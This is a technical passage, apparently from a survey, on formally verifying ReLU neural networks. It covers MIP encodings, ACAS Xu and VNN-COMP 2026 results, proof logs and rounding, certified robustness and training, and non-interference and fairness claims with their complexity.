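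Mixed-integer programming hands the same search to a general-purpose solver. Sälzer and Lange give the usual encoding. For a unit with weighted sum a and output r, it adds a helper variable s and a switch z that must be 0 or 1:

a = r − s, r ≥ 0, s ≥ 0, r ≤ M⁺(1 − z), s ≤ M⁻z.

Here a lies between −M⁻ and M⁺. If z = 0, then s = 0 and r = a, so the unit is on. If z = 1, then r = 0 and the unit is off. The solver first lets z be any fraction between 0 and 1. Eliminating s and z then gives the same upper line as before, and the same bound of ½ for the example. The solver next solves the cases z = 0 and z = 1 separately. Smaller values of M⁺ and M⁻ give tighter bounds, so when α,β-CROWN uses mixed-integer programming, as it does for smaller networks, it first computes M⁺ and M⁻ by bound propagation.

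Albarghouthi separates constraint solving, which is complete, from bound propagation, which is approximate. The best tools of 2026 combine them, using fast linear bounds inside a branch-and-bound search on graphics processors.

The number of unstable units depends on how a network is written as well as on the function it computes. Suppose a unit is always on and outputs z. An equivalent network could compute z as ReLU(z − c) − ReLU(c − z) + c, and if c lies within the range of z, both of these units are unstable. ReluSplitter, a tool by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, creates harder test problems by rewriting networks so that stable units become unstable but the function stays the same. The two leading verifiers of 2026 solved all 120 problems in the ReluSplitter benchmark, which also contains the original networks. SuperSimple, which uses bound propagation without splitting, proved only 28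 of the 96 true properties.

### Measured cost on ACAS Xu

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, and the 45 networks from an early prototype are the field's oldest shared benchmark. Each network has five inputs that describe the positions and speeds of two aircraft, six hidden layers of 50 ReLU units, and about 13,000 parameters. Its five outputs are scores for the possible advice, which is either "clear of conflict" or a turn to the left or right. Researchers check four properties on all 45 networks and six more on one network each, which makes 186 problems.

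Before 2017, specialised tools could handle a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. General-purpose solvers split on every unit and in practice came close to their worst case of 2ⁿ subproblems for n units. Reluplex, the verifier of Katz and colleagues, postponed the splits. It gives each unit one variable for its weighted sum and another for its output, and allows their values to be temporarily inconsistent. It corrects the inconsistencies one at a time with steps borrowed from the simplex method, and splits on a unit only when these corrections fail. Many units never needed a split. The original running times still ranged from seconds to days, and some problems never finished.

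The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds per problem. α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck each solved all 186 problems, proving 139 properties and refuting 47. PyRAT comes from the French research institute CEA-List, and Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built Vibecheck in two months with the coding agent Claude Code. PyRAT finished many of its proofs in one to two seconds. On one true property that eight of the thirteen tools failed to settle in time, the three tools that solved every problem took 12.9 to 18.1 seconds.

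Better hardware may explain part of the speed-up, since most of the tools used a graphics processor. It doesn't explain all of it, because nnenum proved the same 139 properties on ordinary processors within the limit. Splitting is still essential, as SuperSimple proved only 54 of the 139 properties, although it found 38 of the 47 counterexamples.

### Why few inputs help

A unit in the first hidden layer switches on or off along a flat boundary in the space of inputs. With two inputs, the boundaries are straight lines, and three lines cut the plane into at most seven regions. That is one fewer than the 2³ = 8 possible on/off patterns of three units, and the gap widens quickly as the number of lines grows. Froese and colleagues use the general bound, which is on the order of mᵈ regions for m units and d inputs. For 50 units and five inputs, the exact maximum is 2,369,936 regions, compared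 with about a million billion on/off patterns.

Each deeper layer can divide these regions further. Within a region, the next layer is still a linear function of the same five inputs, so its 50 units can split the region into at most 2,369,936 pieces. Six such layers allow at most about 10³⁸ regions, so most of the 2 × 10⁹⁰ activation patterns can never occur, though 10³⁸ regions are still too many for any program to visit.

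For a fixed number of inputs, mᵈ is polynomial in m, but each added input raises the exponent. Complexity theorists prefer a stronger guarantee, fixed-parameter tractability, which confines the rapid growth to a factor that depends only on d. Froese and colleagues prove this for a related question, whether a single ReLU layer ever maps two different input vectors to the same output. Their algorithm's running time is (d + 1)ᵈ times a polynomial, so with five inputs the factor is 6⁵ = 7,776, however many units the layer has. For a basic output bound, whether a network with one hidden layer and no biases ever gives a positive output, their algorithm has only the weaker guarantee, with a factor of about 2mᵈ⁻¹. If the parameter is instead the number of ReLU units, the stronger guarantee holds, because k units require at most 2ᵏ linear programs.

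When a network has few inputs, verifiers can split the input ranges. Dividing each of five ranges into ten parts gives 100,000 small boxes, each with few unstable units. Dividing a 784-pixel image of a handwritten digit the same way would give 10⁷⁸⁴ boxes. PyRAT therefore splits inputs on smaller problems and units on larger ReLU networks.

The competition's problems with up to six inputs show how well this works. In the table, the Cersyve problems test whether a learned safety rule holds in every state of a simulated control task. The TLL problems test whether the output of a randomly generated network stays above or below a given number.

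| Benchmark | Inputs | Parameters | Solved by α,β-CROWN | True properties that SuperSimple proved without splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLL | 2 | 17,000 to 67 million | 32 of 32 | 0 of 20 |
| Cersyve | 2 to 6 | 1,000 to 4,000 | 12 of 12 | 0 of 6 |
| LinearizeNN | 4 | 203,000 | 60 of 60 | 14 of 59 |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 13,000 | 186 of 186 | 54 of 139 |

The largest TLL network has about 5,000 times as many parameters as an ACAS Xu network, yet four complete verifiers solved every TLL problem, taking at most ten minutes on each. The parameter count somewhat overstates the difficulty, because many of the weights are zero and the networks' special structure permits fast verification. Even so, the number of parameters is a poor guide to how much computation verification takes when a network has only two inputs.

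### Proofs that a third party can check

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but when a verifier reports that a property is proved, the user usually has to trust the program. In the 2026 competition, eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong. Many of these answers were invalid or missing counterexamples. They included most of the 955 errors by a new tool called Agate, whose developer later found a bug in the code that wrote out counterexamples. A false proof is harder to detect because the organisers generally notice it only if another tool finds a valid counterexample.

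SobolBox evaluates the network at many points, searches for the highest and lowest outputs, and reports a property as proved if it finds no violation. These answers are unsound, as its developer says, so they are not certificates even when they are right. On ACAS Xu they were right, and SobolBox received credit for 115 proved properties and no penalty.

A proof log would let a user check the result without trusting the verifier. For a ReLU network, it can list the cases and give a short calculation for each. The claim that the message scorer's score never exceeds 2 has a complete log of four lines, since h₃ is always off:

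| h₁ | h₂ | Score | Limits to add up | Resulting bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 3t + w − 2 | 3 × (t ≤ 1) and 1 × (w ≤ 1) | 2 |
| on | off | 2t + 2w − 2 | 2 × (t ≤ 1) and 2 × (w ≤ 1) | 2 |
| off | on | t − w | 1 × (t ≤ 1) and 1 × (−w ≤ 0) | 1 |
| off | off | 0 | none | 0 |

In the first line, multiplying t ≤ 1 by 3 and adding w ≤ 1 gives 3t + w ≤ 4, so the score is at most 2. For each case, the log needs to record only the multipliers. Finding them may take a long search, but a short program can check them exactly by multiplying and adding fractions. By Farkas' lemma, suitable multipliers exist whenever a linear program has no solution. The checker must also confirm that the listed cases cover every allowed input.

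The weakness of such logs is their length. A proof with a million cases needs a million lines, unless the verifier can merge cases. Several groups have built verifiers that produce proofs. The competition doesn't require proofs as of 2026, but Ladner and colleagues name mandatory proofs as a longer-term goal.

### Rounding

Rounding affects a proof in two places, the verifier's own arithmetic and the arithmetic of the network it describes.

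A verifier that computes an upper bound of 1.9999999 may have rounded down a true value slightly above 2. It can prevent this by rounding every upper bound up and every lower bound down, though this makes the bounds slightly looser. PyRAT's developers say that it remains sound under floating-point arithmetic on ordinary processors, but they don't promise this for graphics processors. Checking a log with exact fractions also removes this source of error.

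Exact fractions don't account for rounding in the network's own arithmetic, because the log still describes a network that never rounds. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, 16,777,216 + 1 gives 16,777,216, because the format has no room for the last binary digit. Adding 16,777,216, 1 and −16,777,216 in that order therefore gives 0, while adding the two large numbers first gives 1. Processors and software libraries add the terms of a weighted sum in different orders, so the same network can produce slightly different outputs on different machines.

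Earlier editions of the competition allowed for this by accepting counterexamples that narrowly missed the stated conditions. Ladner and colleagues point out that this changes the problem. One tool could prove the original property while another found an input that violated only the loosened version, and both answers would count as correct. Under the 2026 rules, only a counterexample that meets the original conditions exactly can overturn a proof, although one whose output narrowly misses them still earns points. The organisers compute the outputs with one fixed program so that their verdicts are reproducible. They acknowledge that this program also rounds, so its verdict on a borderline case may not hold for other software.

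A margin solves the problem for most practical purposes. If an engineer can show that rounding changes the message scorer's output by at most 0.001, the certificate for a limit of 2 guarantees that the running program never gives a score above 2.001. To guarantee a limit of 2, the engineer would have to certify 1.999, which is impossible here because the score can reach 2.

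## Local robustness

A classifier is locally robust at an input if no small change to that input alters the classification. For a network f, an input x and a distance ε, the exact claim is:

for every x′ within distance ε of x, f(x′) = f(x).

Researchers usually measure distance by the largest change to any single input value, which they call the L∞ distance. Digital images store brightness as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so ε = 2/255 means that each value can rise or fall by at most two steps. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 values, so up to 5³⁰⁷², or about 10²¹⁴⁷, images lie within this distance of it, and a certificate covers all of them. A counterexample to local robustness is usually called an adversarial example, and a program that searches for one is called an attack.

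In the message scorer, the message with t = 0.8 and w = 0.9 scores 1.4. If t and w can each change by up to ε, the lowest possible score is 2(0.7 − 2ε) = 1.4 − 4ε, as long as h₁ stays on. The verdict "dangerous" requires a score of at least 1, so the network is locally robust at this message for every ε up to 0.1. With ε = 0.11 it is no longer robust, because t = 0.69 and w = 0.79 give a score of 0.96.

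### An output bound on a small box

Under L∞, the allowed inputs form a box around x. A classifier with several classes has one output per class and assigns each input to the class with the highest output. Wurm turns local robustness into an output bound, without changing the network, by requiring the output for the original class to be at least as high as every other output for every input in the box. A verifier can treat each comparison as a bound on the difference between two outputs, so a network with 200 classes needs 199 bounds for each image.

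Local robustness often takes little compute to certify, mainly because the box is small. For the example message, one linear program was enough at ε = 0.05 because every unit was stable. Above 0.05, h₂ becomes unstable, and above 0.35, h₁ does too. In large networks too, a larger ε makes more units unstable, so the verifier may have to examine more cases.

In the worst case, the problem is as hard as bounding outputs in general. Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, prove that deciding whether an attack can succeed is NP-complete, which makes certifying local robustness co-NP-complete. Their proof turns a logical formula into a classifier:

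1. The classifier has one input for each logical variable. The starting point x sets every input to ½, and ε is also ½, so the allowed inputs are all those between 0 and 1.
2. The network rounds each input, treating values above ½ as true and the rest as false.
3. At the starting point, the output is class 0. Everywhere else it is class 1 if the rounded values make the formula true, and class 0 if they don't.

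An attack can succeed exactly when the formula can be true. For the previous section's formula, "(p or q) and (not p or q)", the input p = 0 and q = 1 is a successful attack. Adding the clause "not q" rules out every attack.

The second step needs some care, because a ReLU network is continuous and cannot jump from 0 to 1 at ½. Marro and Lombardi assume that inputs have fixed precision, as stored images do. If neighbouring values are at least μ apart, two ReLU units can make the whole rise between ½ and the next value:

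step(x) = (ReLU(x − ½) − ReLU(x − ½ − μ)) / μ.

Wurm proves that certifying local robustness is co-NP-complete for real-valued inputs under L∞. His argument that short counterexamples exist requires the region around the input to have flat sides, so it does not extend to Euclidean distance, where the region is a ball. Marro and Lombardi's result covers Euclidean distance because their inputs have fixed precision, which makes any counterexample short.

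The box in their proof spans the whole range of inputs, while local robustness concerns only small changes to one input. But the networks of Froese and colleagues, described earlier, show that a tiny region around one point can be just as hard to certify.

### Choosing weights that make a network robust

Marro and Lombardi show that training a network to be robust is harder, in the worst case, than attacking or certifying a finished one. They ask whether some permitted choice of parameters (weights and biases) makes a network robust at a single given input, so that every nearby input gets the same class. This problem is Σ₂ᴾ-complete because it combines two quantifiers, "there exists" over the parameters and "for all" over the nearby inputs.

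The proof uses almost the same classifier as before, but some logical variables become parameters. For example, if p is a parameter and q is an input in the formula "p and q", setting p = 0 makes the formula false for every q, so the network is robust.

The restriction to permitted parameters is essential because otherwise a developer could set every weight to zero, and the network would be perfectly robust since it would always give the same answer. In the proof, the parameters that stand for logical variables must be 0 or 1. In practice, the main restriction would be a minimum accuracy.

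Marro and Lombardi suggest that this result helps to explain why researchers keep breaking defences that had seemed robust, such as defensive distillation, which Carlini and Wagner defeated in 2016. A worst-case theorem cannot establish that explanation, and the paper also offers simpler ones. An attacker needs only one bad input, while a defender must protect a large set of inputs without losing much accuracy. The theorem also does not rule out robust training, because a developer can use any parameters that turn out to work and does not need a procedure that always finds them.

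### Exact distances and estimates

Marro and Lombardi also measured how much computation exact answers take on small networks. They took about 2,300 test images each from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For each image, they used an exact solver, MIPVerify, to find the distance to the nearest adversarial example, which is harder than checking one value of ε. They did this for nine networks per collection, with between 2,000 and 80,000 parameters.

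The experiment took about 45,000 core-hours, or roughly an hour on one processor core for each image and network. The solver still failed to determine the exact distance for an average of 12% of the MNIST images and 16% of the CIFAR-10 images.

Estimating robustness took far less computation. A pool of seven attacks with fast settings finished in about eight hours on one desktop computer. On average, the closest adversarial examples it found were only 2% to 5% farther away than the true nearest ones. For ordinary images and small networks, attacks therefore give a good idea of how robust a classifier is, but they cannot replace a certificate.

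### The 2026 competition

More than half of the problems in the main track of the 2026 verification competition concern local robustness or a close variant, so this property has the best data on how much computation certification takes. Ladner and colleagues report that the track contained 24 benchmarks, chosen because at least half of the participants had voted for them. The benchmarks had 3,373 problems in total, with time limits that added up to 132 hours, an average of 141 seconds per problem.

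Teams could choose among three types of rented machine. Ten of the thirteen tools ran on one with 32 virtual processors and a graphics card with 24 GB of memory. The other three used a machine with 64 virtual processors and no graphics card. Tools earned no extra points for finishing before the time limit. The best tool on each benchmark received 100 points and the others a proportionate share, so a benchmark with 12 problems counted as much as one with 1,080.

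The table gives the results for the four tools that decided the most problems and for SuperSimple, the deliberately simple baseline.

| Tool | Problems decided | Proofs | Counterexamples | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 (94%) | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 (92%) | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 2,679 (79%) | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 (78%) | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
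| SuperSimple | 1,551 (46%) | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |

SuperSimple, which runs a standard attack before bound propagation, found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs. Most false claims in the competition therefore took little compute to refute, but simple bounds were not enough to prove most of the true ones.

Vibecheck came second with 2,279 of a possible 2,400 points, behind α,β-CROWN with 2,344. AI models, mainly Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, wrote most of Vibecheck's code. If such models can write a leading verifier, most of the remaining work in certification is probably the computation for each proof.

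A few tools gave most of the wrong answers. NeuralSAT gave 94, 86 of them on one benchmark, safeNLP. It decided 89% of the problems there, but the penalties reduced its score to zero. α,β-CROWN gave one wrong answer, on SoundnessBench, which the tool's own developers made to test for such mistakes.

### How the choice of problems affects the success rates

The success rates depend on which problems are included, so α,β-CROWN might not be able to certify or refute 94% of the claims an engineer cares about. Almost a third of the problems come from safeNLP, whose networks have only about 4,000 parameters. Without this benchmark, α,β-CROWN's rate falls slightly, from 94% to 91%, but SuperSimple's falls from 46% to 32%.

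SafeNLP resembles the message scorer. A language model converts each sentence into a list of numbers, and a small network uses a version of that list reduced to 30 numbers to sort the sentences into two classes. One task is to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. The allowed inputs form a box containing the number lists for reworded versions of one sentence. α,β-CROWN decided all 1,080 problems, proving 418 and finding counterexamples for 662.

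These answers are about lists of numbers, and some of the counterexamples may not correspond to any sentence. The certificates do not cover the language model, and they apply to a new rewording only if its numbers fall inside the box.

Other benchmarks leave out easy problems on purpose. The designers of the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks removed every image that basic bound propagation could certify. They knew of adversarial examples for about 18% of the images they kept, which could expose unsound tools. Success rates on these benchmarks therefore probably understate how often a verifier would succeed on random images. The benchmark for vision transformers also leaves out almost all images that a standard attack can break, so Ladner and colleagues warn that it may fail to reveal false proofs.

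| Benchmark | Parameters | Problems | Proofs by α,β-CROWN | Counterexamples by α,β-CROWN | Undecided by α,β-CROWN | Proofs by SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 | 161 |
| CORA | 0.6 to 1.1 million | 180 | 25 | 127 | 28 | 21 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 | 0 |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 | 0 |
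| VGG16 | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These differences depend on more than network size. α,β-CROWN proved every claim about VGG16, by far the largest network here, but some of those claims allow changes to only one pixel. No tool certified any traffic-sign problem. The traffic-sign networks restrict most weights, and sometimes the signals between layers, to −1 or 1, so a tiny change in an input can make a signal jump from one value to the other.

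Comparing results from different years does not measure progress cleanly either, because the problems change. The main track had 16 benchmarks in 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Ladner and colleagues propose that future editions include benchmarks designed to track progress from year to year.

### Training for cheaper proofs

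Developers can reduce the computation needed for certification by training networks for which simple bounds are tight. Ordinary training reduces a network's errors on the training examples. Certified training also reduces the largest error that bound propagation cannot rule out in a box around each example.

For example, interval arithmetic gives loose bounds for ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), the function from the previous section that is always 0. Giving both terms a weight of 0 leaves the function unchanged, but interval arithmetic then gives exactly 0. Ordinary training favours neither version, whereas certified training favours the second.

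Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained six image classifiers for the Challenging Certified Training benchmark. He used MTL-IBP, a certified training method that combines the errors on attacked images with the errors that interval bounds allow. Kaulen then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, and Ladner and colleagues report the results. Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly, and certified accuracy is the share that the verifier also proves robust.

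| Images and ε | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

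The verifier left 2,994 of the 60,000 queries (5%) undecided. Running those queries one after another would take about 35 days without deciding any of them.

Undecided queries can also make it impossible to tell which network is more robust. At ε = 2/255, the wide network has a certified accuracy of 60.28%, compared with 66.04% for the narrower one. If all the undecided images were robust, the figures would be 74.61% for the wide network and 72.62% for the narrower one. The wide network could therefore be more robust, and have a lower certified accuracy only because it is harder to verify.

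The competition used 60 of these queries, ten for each network. Kaulen sampled them by difficulty, so 30% had been undecided after 1,000 seconds, compared with 5% of the full set. α,β-CROWN decided 38 of the 60 (63%) with an average time limit of six minutes. It had previously decided 95% of all queries about the same networks, but with more time for each.

Certified training lowers accuracy. Ordinary networks can classify more than 95% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, while networks trained for certification reach about 84% at ε = 2/255 and 57% at 8/255. Part of this loss comes from robustness itself, because a network that must ignore larger changes can use less of the detail in an image. Another part comes from making the network easy to verify, because training then also avoids networks that are robust but have loose bounds.

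The small networks of Marro and Lombardi help to separate the accuracy lost by training on attacked images from the accuracy lost by making verification easier. On CIFAR-10, their three architectures reached accuracies of 48% to 56% with ordinary training and 45% to 51% after training on attacked images. A third method also discouraged unstable units and removed some weights, which makes exact verification faster. Its accuracy was only 32% to 37%, so most of the loss came from making verification easier. On MNIST, the third method lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point more than training on attacked images did, which suggests that the loss depends heavily on the task.

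### From single inputs to a safety claim

A local certificate covers one input and the inputs very close to it. An engineer could certify a million photographs at ε = 2/255 and still have no guarantee for the next one a camera takes, because two different photographs almost always differ by more than two brightness steps in at least one pixel.

Certifying more inputs cannot establish global robustness, which requires local robustness at every input. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2023) proves that every classifier with real-valued inputs and at least two classes fails to be locally robust at some input, however small ε is. On a straight line from an input of one class to an input of another, the classification must change at some point, and inputs of different classes lie within any distance of that point.

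One example has a single input variable and five training points. The points 0, 0.3 and 0.4 belong to class 0, while 0.7 and 1 belong to class 1. A standard program learns a classifier with a decision boundary at about 0.6946, which classifies all five points correctly. The training point nearest the boundary is 0.7, which is 0.0054 away. With ε = 0.005, the classifier is therefore locally robust at every training point, but it is not robust at 0.695, which is only 0.0004 from the boundary.

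A certificate for one image is a true statement about that image and its neighbours, though it would be a mistake to present it as a property of the whole network. Izza and Marques-Silva therefore go too far when they conclude that any competition results showing networks to be robust are "necessarily incorrect".

A failure of local robustness can also be harmless. In the message scorer, t = w = 0.75 gives a score of exactly 1, so the slightest reduction changes the verdict to "safe". Any scorer with a threshold has borderline messages like this. The dangerous failures involve clearly threatening messages whose scores happen to be close to the threshold, and certificates for other messages cannot rule those out.

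If engineers certify a random sample of inputs, they can estimate how often the network is robust on inputs of the same kind. This estimate offers little protection against an attacker who chooses unusual inputs.

The distance measure also limits what the claim covers. An L∞ box includes faint noise that no camera would produce, but it may exclude a slight rotation of the picture, because rotation changes many pixels by a large amount. Some of the competition's benchmarks describe realistic changes more directly, such as MetaRoom, which covers the images a camera could record after a small movement. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of MetaRoom's 100 claims, but typical movements are a shift of a hundredth of a millimetre or a turn of 0.00025 degrees. Another benchmark uses a second network to generate slanted versions of handwritten digits. Several tools decided all 72 of its problems, but the certificates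 cover only the distortions that the second network can generate.

Local robustness also does not imply that the classification is correct. A network may rate a threatening message as safe and give the same wrong rating to every small rewording. Certified accuracy excludes such cases by comparing the network's output with a human-supplied label, but new inputs do not have labels yet.

### Checking each input when it arrives

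A system can check each input as it arrives instead of certifying inputs in advance. Marro and Lombardi propose Counter-Attack, which runs an exact attack on every input. If the attack finds a point within distance ε that the network classifies differently, the system flags the input and passes it to a slower model or a person. Otherwise it returns the network's answer.

This protects inputs that nobody certified beforehand. Suppose an attacker takes a message x that the network classifies correctly and changes it by at most ε into x′, which the network classifies differently. Distance is symmetric, so x also lies within ε of x′. The attack on x′ finds x or another nearby message with a different verdict, and the system flags x′.

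To defeat the check, an attacker must make a larger change and find an x′ such that the network gives the same wrong answer for every input within ε of x′. Marro and Lombardi prove that this problem is Σ₂ᴾ-complete, so in the worst case defeating the check is harder than running it. They add that defeating it would probably be easy in practice if the attacker could change the input by much more than ε.

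The drawback is that every input now requires a proof. For the wide CIFAR-10 network at ε = 2/255, about one test image in seven was still undecided after 1,000 seconds. A system with that time limit would have to flag those images as well as the ones that are not robust. A faster, incomplete verifier could also be sound, but it would flag even more inputs. Replacing the exact attack with an ordinary one would make the check fast but remove the guarantee.

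## Insensitivity to chosen inputs

An engineer may want to show that the sender's name never affects how the message scorer rates a message. A local robustness certificate can't show this, because it covers only one message and its near neighbours. The new claim covers every allowed message and is about two runs of the network on inputs that differ only in the name.

Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined this property for ordinary computer systems in 1982 and called it non-interference. The definition divides inputs into public ones, which may affect the output, and secret ones, which must not. An input can count as secret even if nobody wants to hide it, such as an applicant's sex when a credit score has to ignore it.

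### Four versions of the claim

Let N be a network, p its public inputs and s its secret ones. There are at least four ways to state that s doesn't matter:

- Exact non-interference: for every p, s and s′, N(p, s) = N(p, s′).
- Counterfactual fairness: swapping one attribute for its alternative never changes the classification. If s runs from 0 to 1, the swap could turn s into 1 − s.
- Insensitivity within δ: for every p, s and s′, the outputs N(p, s) and N(p, s′) differ by at most δ.
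- Closeness of output sets: for two populations of inputs, every output from one population lies within δ of some output from the other, and vice versa.

The network N(p, s) = p + 0.001s, with p and s between 0 and 1, meets only two of them:

| Claim | Does it hold for p + 0.001s? |
|---|---|
| Exact non-interference | No. Changing s from 0 to 1 raises the output by 0.001. |
| Counterfactual fairness, if 0.5 or more means "yes" | No. At p = 0.4995, the output is 0.4995 for s = 0 and 0.5005 for s = 1. |
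| Insensitivity within 0.001 | Yes |
| Closeness within 0.001 of the outputs for s = 0 and for s = 1 | Yes. The outputs run from 0 to 1 and from 0.001 to 1.001. |

Most trained networks probably resemble this one. Wurm notes that a network will fail the exact claim, typically by a margin far too small to matter, if the secret correlates with anything in the training data. The message scorer meets the exact claim only because h₃ happens to stay off.

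Counterfactual fairness is fragile in a different way, because even a tiny effect of s changes the classification of some inputs whose outputs are close to the threshold. A certificate of insensitivity within δ still helps, because it guarantees that changing s won't change the classification of any input whose output is more than δ from the threshold.

Even exact non-interference doesn't prevent a network from inferring the secret from the public inputs. A scorer that ignores the sender's name could still respond to the sender's writing style.

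### Two copies of one network

To compare two runs, an engineer can build a larger network that contains two copies of N. Both copies receive the same p, but one receives s and the other s′. Two more ReLU units compute the size of the difference between the outputs:

D(p, s, s′) = ReLU(N(p, s) − N(p, s′)) + ReLU(N(p, s′) − N(p, s)).

The claim D ≤ δ is an ordinary output bound on the larger network, so an existing verifier can check it. Setting δ = 0 gives the exact claim. A network with several outputs needs one bound for each output.

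Wurm uses the same construction to turn non-interference into network equivalence, the question of whether two networks always give the same output. The two networks are the copies, each of which ignores the other's secret input. Equivalence also has other uses, such as showing that a compressed network behaves like the original.

A verifier can waste a lot of work if it treats the copies as unrelated. In the altered message scorer from earlier, h₃ = max(0, 1.01s − 1). If the verifier computes ranges separately, each copy's score lies between 0 and 3.01, so the two scores could differ by as much as 3.01. Comparing the copies unit by unit gives a much tighter bound. The units h₁ and h₂ don't depend on s, so they are the same in both copies, and h₃ differs by at most 0.01, so the scores also differ by at most 0.01.

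Before the 2026 version of VNN-LIB, engineers had to merge both copies of the network into one model file. In *VNN-LIB 2.0*, Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) object that merging prevents verifiers from sharing bounds between the copies, and that the merged file is not the one deployed. In the new version, a specification can declare that two networks are equal or have the same structure.

### Why the exact claim is co-NP-complete

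Exact non-interference is in co-NP because its definition has a single "for every". To show that it is also co-NP-hard, Wurm considers the case in which every input is secret. Non-interference then means that the network is constant, so it is enough to prove that recognising constant networks is co-NP-hard.

The proof turns a logical formula with m clauses into a network g:

1. Each logical variable has an input z. The network computes 2(z − ½) as the value of the variable and 2(½ − z) as the value of its negation, replacing anything below 0 by 0 and anything above 1 by 1.
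2. The value of a clause is the sum of the values of its parts, but at most 1.
3. M is the sum of the clause values, and the output is g = ReLU(M − (m − 1)).

If every input is 0 or 1, M is the number of true clauses. Rounding other inputs to 0 or 1 (with ½ rounded down) never lowers M, so the maximum of M is the largest number of clauses that can be true together. So g reaches 1 if all the clauses can be true together and is 0 everywhere if they can't. Setting every input to ½ makes all the clause values 0, which gives g = 0 for any formula. The network is therefore constant exactly when the formula is contradictory.

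The network for the example formula from the section on output bounds, "(a or b) and (not a or b)", is not constant, because g = 1 at a = 0, b = 1 and g = 0 at a = b = ½. With the extra clause "not b", g is 0 for every input.

Deciding whether two networks are equivalent is co-NP-complete for the same reason, since g is equivalent to a network that always outputs 0 exactly when the formula is contradictory.

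A network with no public inputs is an extreme case, but one secret input is enough to make the problem hard. Treat the inputs of g as public, add a secret input s between 0 and 1, and compute

u = ReLU(g + s − 1).

If the formula is contradictory, u is always 0. Otherwise some public inputs make g = 1, and for those inputs u = s. Wurm uses this unit to prove that counterfactual fairness is co-NP-complete too. His classifier has two outputs, 1 and 2 − 2u, and picks the class with the higher output. If u is always 0, it always picks the second class. For inputs where u = s, changing s from 0 to 1 lowers the second output from 2 to 0 and changes the classification.

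### Does a tolerance make the claim harder?

Trained networks rarely meet the exact claim, so an engineer will usually need an approximate one. Wurm argues that the approximate claim requires one more quantifier alternation, which puts it one complexity level above the exact claim that verifiers can already check.

Wurm's approximate claim is that the output sets are close. It has the form "for every input in one population there is an input in the other", which places it in Π₂ᴾ. Wurm conjectures that it is among the hardest problems in that class, but nobody has proved this, so an easier method might exist. One difficulty in proving it is that the inputs after "there is" can take any value in a range, including values like ½ that stand for neither true nor false.

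Insensitivity within δ is also an approximate claim, and it has no alternation:

for every p, s and s′: −δ ≤ N(p, s) − N(p, s′) ≤ δ.

These conditions are linear, so by the general argument about real addition, the claim is still in co-NP when a tolerance δ is added. It is co-NP-complete for 0 ≤ δ < 1, because in the network u, changing s either never affects the output or can change it by 1.

The two approximate claims also require different evidence to refute. Anyone can refute insensitivity within δ by presenting p, s and s′ and running the network twice. Refuting closeness of output sets requires an output from one population and a proof that no input in the other population gives a similar output, and finding that proof is itself a certification problem.

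The useful claim depends on the engineer's concern. If the worry is that the same message would get a different score under another name, insensitivity within δ addresses it directly. If the worry is that an observer could tell from an output which population the input came from, there may be no natural pairs to compare. For example, an auditor might ask whether outputs reveal that a record was in the training data, but no swap of an input turns a record that was in the data into one that was not. Wurm's argument that the useful claim is a level higher is more convincing here.

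Wurm lists as an open problem whether any claim weaker than exact non-interference but stronger than closeness of output sets is both meaningful for trained networks and decidable at the first level. Insensitivity within δ seems to be such a claim when the secret is a separate input. It follows from exact non-interference. It also implies closeness of output sets if both populations have the same range of public inputs, because each input (p, s) in one population then has a partner (p, s′) in the other.

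The implication doesn't work in reverse. Consider

N(p, s) = ReLU(p − s) + ReLU(s − p) = |p − s|,

with p between 0 and 1 and s equal to 0 or 1. For s = 0 the output is p, and for s = 1 it is 1 − p. The set of possible outputs runs from 0 to 1 in both cases, so the distance between the sets is zero. Yet at p = 0, changing s moves the output from 0 to 1.

This example also counts against Wurm's view that closeness of output sets protects against any observer who sees only the output. The sets show which outputs are possible but not how often each occurs. If p is nearly always below 0.1, an output near 0 almost certainly means s = 0, and an output near 1 almost certainly means s = 1. Ruling out such guesses requires a claim about probabilities.

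### Robustness over all inputs

The best measurements of how much computation it takes to compare two runs come from work on global robustness. Global robustness uses the same two copies of the network, but every input value may differ between them by up to ε. According to Wurm, individual fairness, which requires a network to treat similar people similarly, is a case of global robustness.

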